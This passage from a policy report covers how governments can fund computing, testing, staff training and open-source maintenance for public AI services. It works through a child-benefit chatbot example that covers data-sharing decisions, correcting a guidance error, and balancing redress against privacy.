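Public computing capacity can help countries that can't afford their own. Stinckwich and colleagues put the cost of training a single large language model at $300 million to $400 million, but most countries don't need to train one. Renting the computing for the latest SEA-LION adaptation would cost about $35,000, roughly a ten-thousandth as much. A public facility would therefore help more countries by letting them adapt and run existing models than by training a single new one.

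India has one of the larger public computing programmes. In 2024 its government approved about 104 billion rupees (roughly $1.25 billion) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, which also pays for data and training. By late 2025 the mission had arranged access to about 38,000 chips at a subsidised price of around 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. Sarvam AI trained its models on this capacity, which is good evidence that public computing can produce a national model, though it doesn't show whether the money improved public services.

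The EU's supercomputing partnership, EuroHPC, has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027, but it mainly serves European users. Stinckwich and colleagues want such facilities to have a mandate to help developing countries too, with development banks sharing the cost. They also call for open standards, so that users can move their work elsewhere, and for contracts that protect users' data and model weights. Without such terms, a ministry that stops relying on a commercial cloud company could become dependent on another government's computers.

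The Alliance puts more emphasis on reducing the need for computing by using small local models built for particular tasks. This is sensible for sorting letters or translating forms, but it may not be enough for a benefits assistant, which has to handle questions nobody anticipated. The two approaches therefore fit different services.

Governments also need somewhere to test models. The university report recommends national or regional evaluation centres that check accuracy, bias and language quality, along with training for officials who buy AI. It gives no budgets for these centres and no results from existing ones. Some of the tools are already free. On 29 October 2026 the Digital Public Goods Alliance and three partners launched the *DPGs for AI Collection*, whose first entries include language datasets, safety tools and a platform for comparing models. Gimpel and Taneja also point to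 compar:IA, a French government service that lets people compare chatbots' answers.

Public bodies need staff who know how to use the tools available to them. Kenya set up a national office for open source in 2025, with funding from the European Commission. The office has trained 70 civil servants in open-source development, security and governance, and plans to train more than 200. That would be enough to give several ministries someone who can question a supplier's claims, though evaluating an AI model takes different skills.

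### Paying for maintenance

Governments often find money to launch a system but not to maintain it. Nearly 40 percent of the deployments the Alliance mapped were still pilots or under construction, including 16 of the 22 it counted for MOSIP. If these succeed, they will all need money for upkeep, and so will the open-source components inside them, many of which have no paying customers.

Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency pays for work on such components. It began in 2022 as the Sovereign Tech Fund, and by late 2024 it had committed more than €23 million to about 60 projects. It has paid for work on Log4j and given €1 million to GNOME, a desktop environment for Linux. The money pays for fixes, tests, documentation and security reviews, which volunteers often have no time for.

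This work is easier to count than the harm it prevents, because nobody can observe the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. But the backlog of AI-reported flaws makes the case for paying maintainers stronger than it was in 2022. One agency can't cover every component that governments use, so a ministry could add 1 percent to each software contract to fund the projects its system depends on. On a $2 million contract that would be $20,000, four times the yearly fee that the DHIS2 project suggests for a public body in a low-income country.

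Funders should also look at results after launch. Stinckwich and colleagues suggest making renewed funding depend on regular reports about how many people a service reaches, how well it fits local needs, what it costs, what harm it has done and who maintains it. The Alliance acknowledges that its count of deployments doesn't measure benefits to citizens. A bad report shouldn't automatically end funding, because families who depend on the service would suffer most. It would be better to require a repair plan and pay for the repairs before deciding whether to close the service.

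### A benefits assistant in a national language

Suppose a ministry wants an assistant that answers parents' questions about child benefit in the national language, which two million people speak. The ministry chooses an open-weight base model whose training data are secret. A supplier fine-tunes the model on 4,000 past letters from which clerks have removed the names. The assistant looks up the current rules in official documents, and parents who sign in with their national ID can also ask about their own claim.

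Before launch, the ministry decides how widely to share each part. "Gated" means that only approved users can get it.

| Part | Decision | Reason | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards for records and payment messages | Open | Any supplier can connect to the service or take it over | The national digital agency |
| Application code | Open | Other agencies can reuse it, and outsiders can check how it applies the income limit | The official in charge of the service, who also arranges security fixes |
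| Adapted weights | Gated | The model might repeat unusual details from the letters | The ministry's AI manager, who approves requests from public bodies and universities |
| Training data (the 4,000 letters) | Gated | A rare illness or family situation could identify someone even without a name | A data steward, with a committee that includes parents |
| Case records | Closed | They contain private information, and the public doesn't need them to check the service | The head of the benefits agency |
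| Security settings | Closed | Passwords, filter rules and alarm thresholds would help an attacker | The ministry's head of security |

Some of these decisions need exceptions. Parents should be able to see their own case records, and the ministry can publish a summary of each security audit without revealing the settings. The supplier could also train a second version of the model on invented letters. If that version passes the safety tests, the ministry can publish its weights and training examples, which would let other countries that use the same language use them.

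The application code could qualify as a digital public good by itself, but the whole assistant could not under the current rule, because the letters aren't open. The university report's proposal might let the ministry keep access to the letters restricted. The certifiers would still have to decide how to treat the base model's secret training data, which no data trust controls.

Suppose that on 1 January the age limit for the benefit rises from 16 to 18, but nobody replaces the old guidance. For nine days the assistant tells parents of 17-year-olds that they don't qualify. When one mother complains, the policy team corrects the document the same day, because it is listed in the responsibility map as the owner of the guidance.

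The agency then searches its logs and finds 212 conversations with the same mistake. In 140 of them the parent had signed in, so staff can write to those families and invite them to claim. The other 72 were anonymous, so the agency can reach those parents only through public notices. It pays everyone who qualifies from 1 January and doesn't ask anyone to prove what the assistant told them. The supplier isn't at fault, so the ministry bears the cost.

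In this example, redress conflicts with privacy. If the agency deleted its logs every night, it couldn't find the families, but if it kept them for years, a thief could learn a great deal about people's lives. Keeping them for 90 days would be a reasonable compromise for this service, because a mistake in the rules is likely to be discovered within that time.

### Where these conditions fail

Small states may lack staff who can design tests for a model, notice when the results look wrong and work out why. Most governments could find the hours needed to mark the answers. Suppose a ministry uses 300 ordinary questions and 300 harmful requests, and two native speakers each spend four minutes marking every answer. One round takes 80 hours, so four rounds a year take 320 hours, or about two months of one person's work. A country with three official languages would need three times as much.

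A regional centre could employ such a person for ten countries, as well as write the software and simulate attacks. But each country would still need its own speakers to mark the answers, which is hardest for the smallest languages. One policymaker told Stinckwich and colleagues about Pacific languages with a few thousand speakers, which have almost no commercial value to AI companies. In such a community, the people who mark the answers may be the ones who wrote the training examples, so they could easily miss their own mistakes.

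Some people interviewed for the university report suggested that a government buying a ready-made service can rely more on the supplier's assurances and on outside audits. This saves scarce staff time, but an audit in English reveals little about how the service answers in Tongan. Small states also have little power to demand better evidence. Several of them could become more attractive customers by buying together, provided they could agree on terms.

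The conditions also have no effect on people who don't buy, run or fund public systems, such as criminals who download open-weight models.

A state that can't test an assistant properly can still use AI in a more limited way. The model could find the relevant official passage and show it to the parent without writing an answer, or draft a reply for a clerk to correct and send. Both options are slower or less convenient than a chatbot, and clerks can miss errors too. But a parent who gets the official text, or a letter signed by a named official, can rely on it in an appeal.
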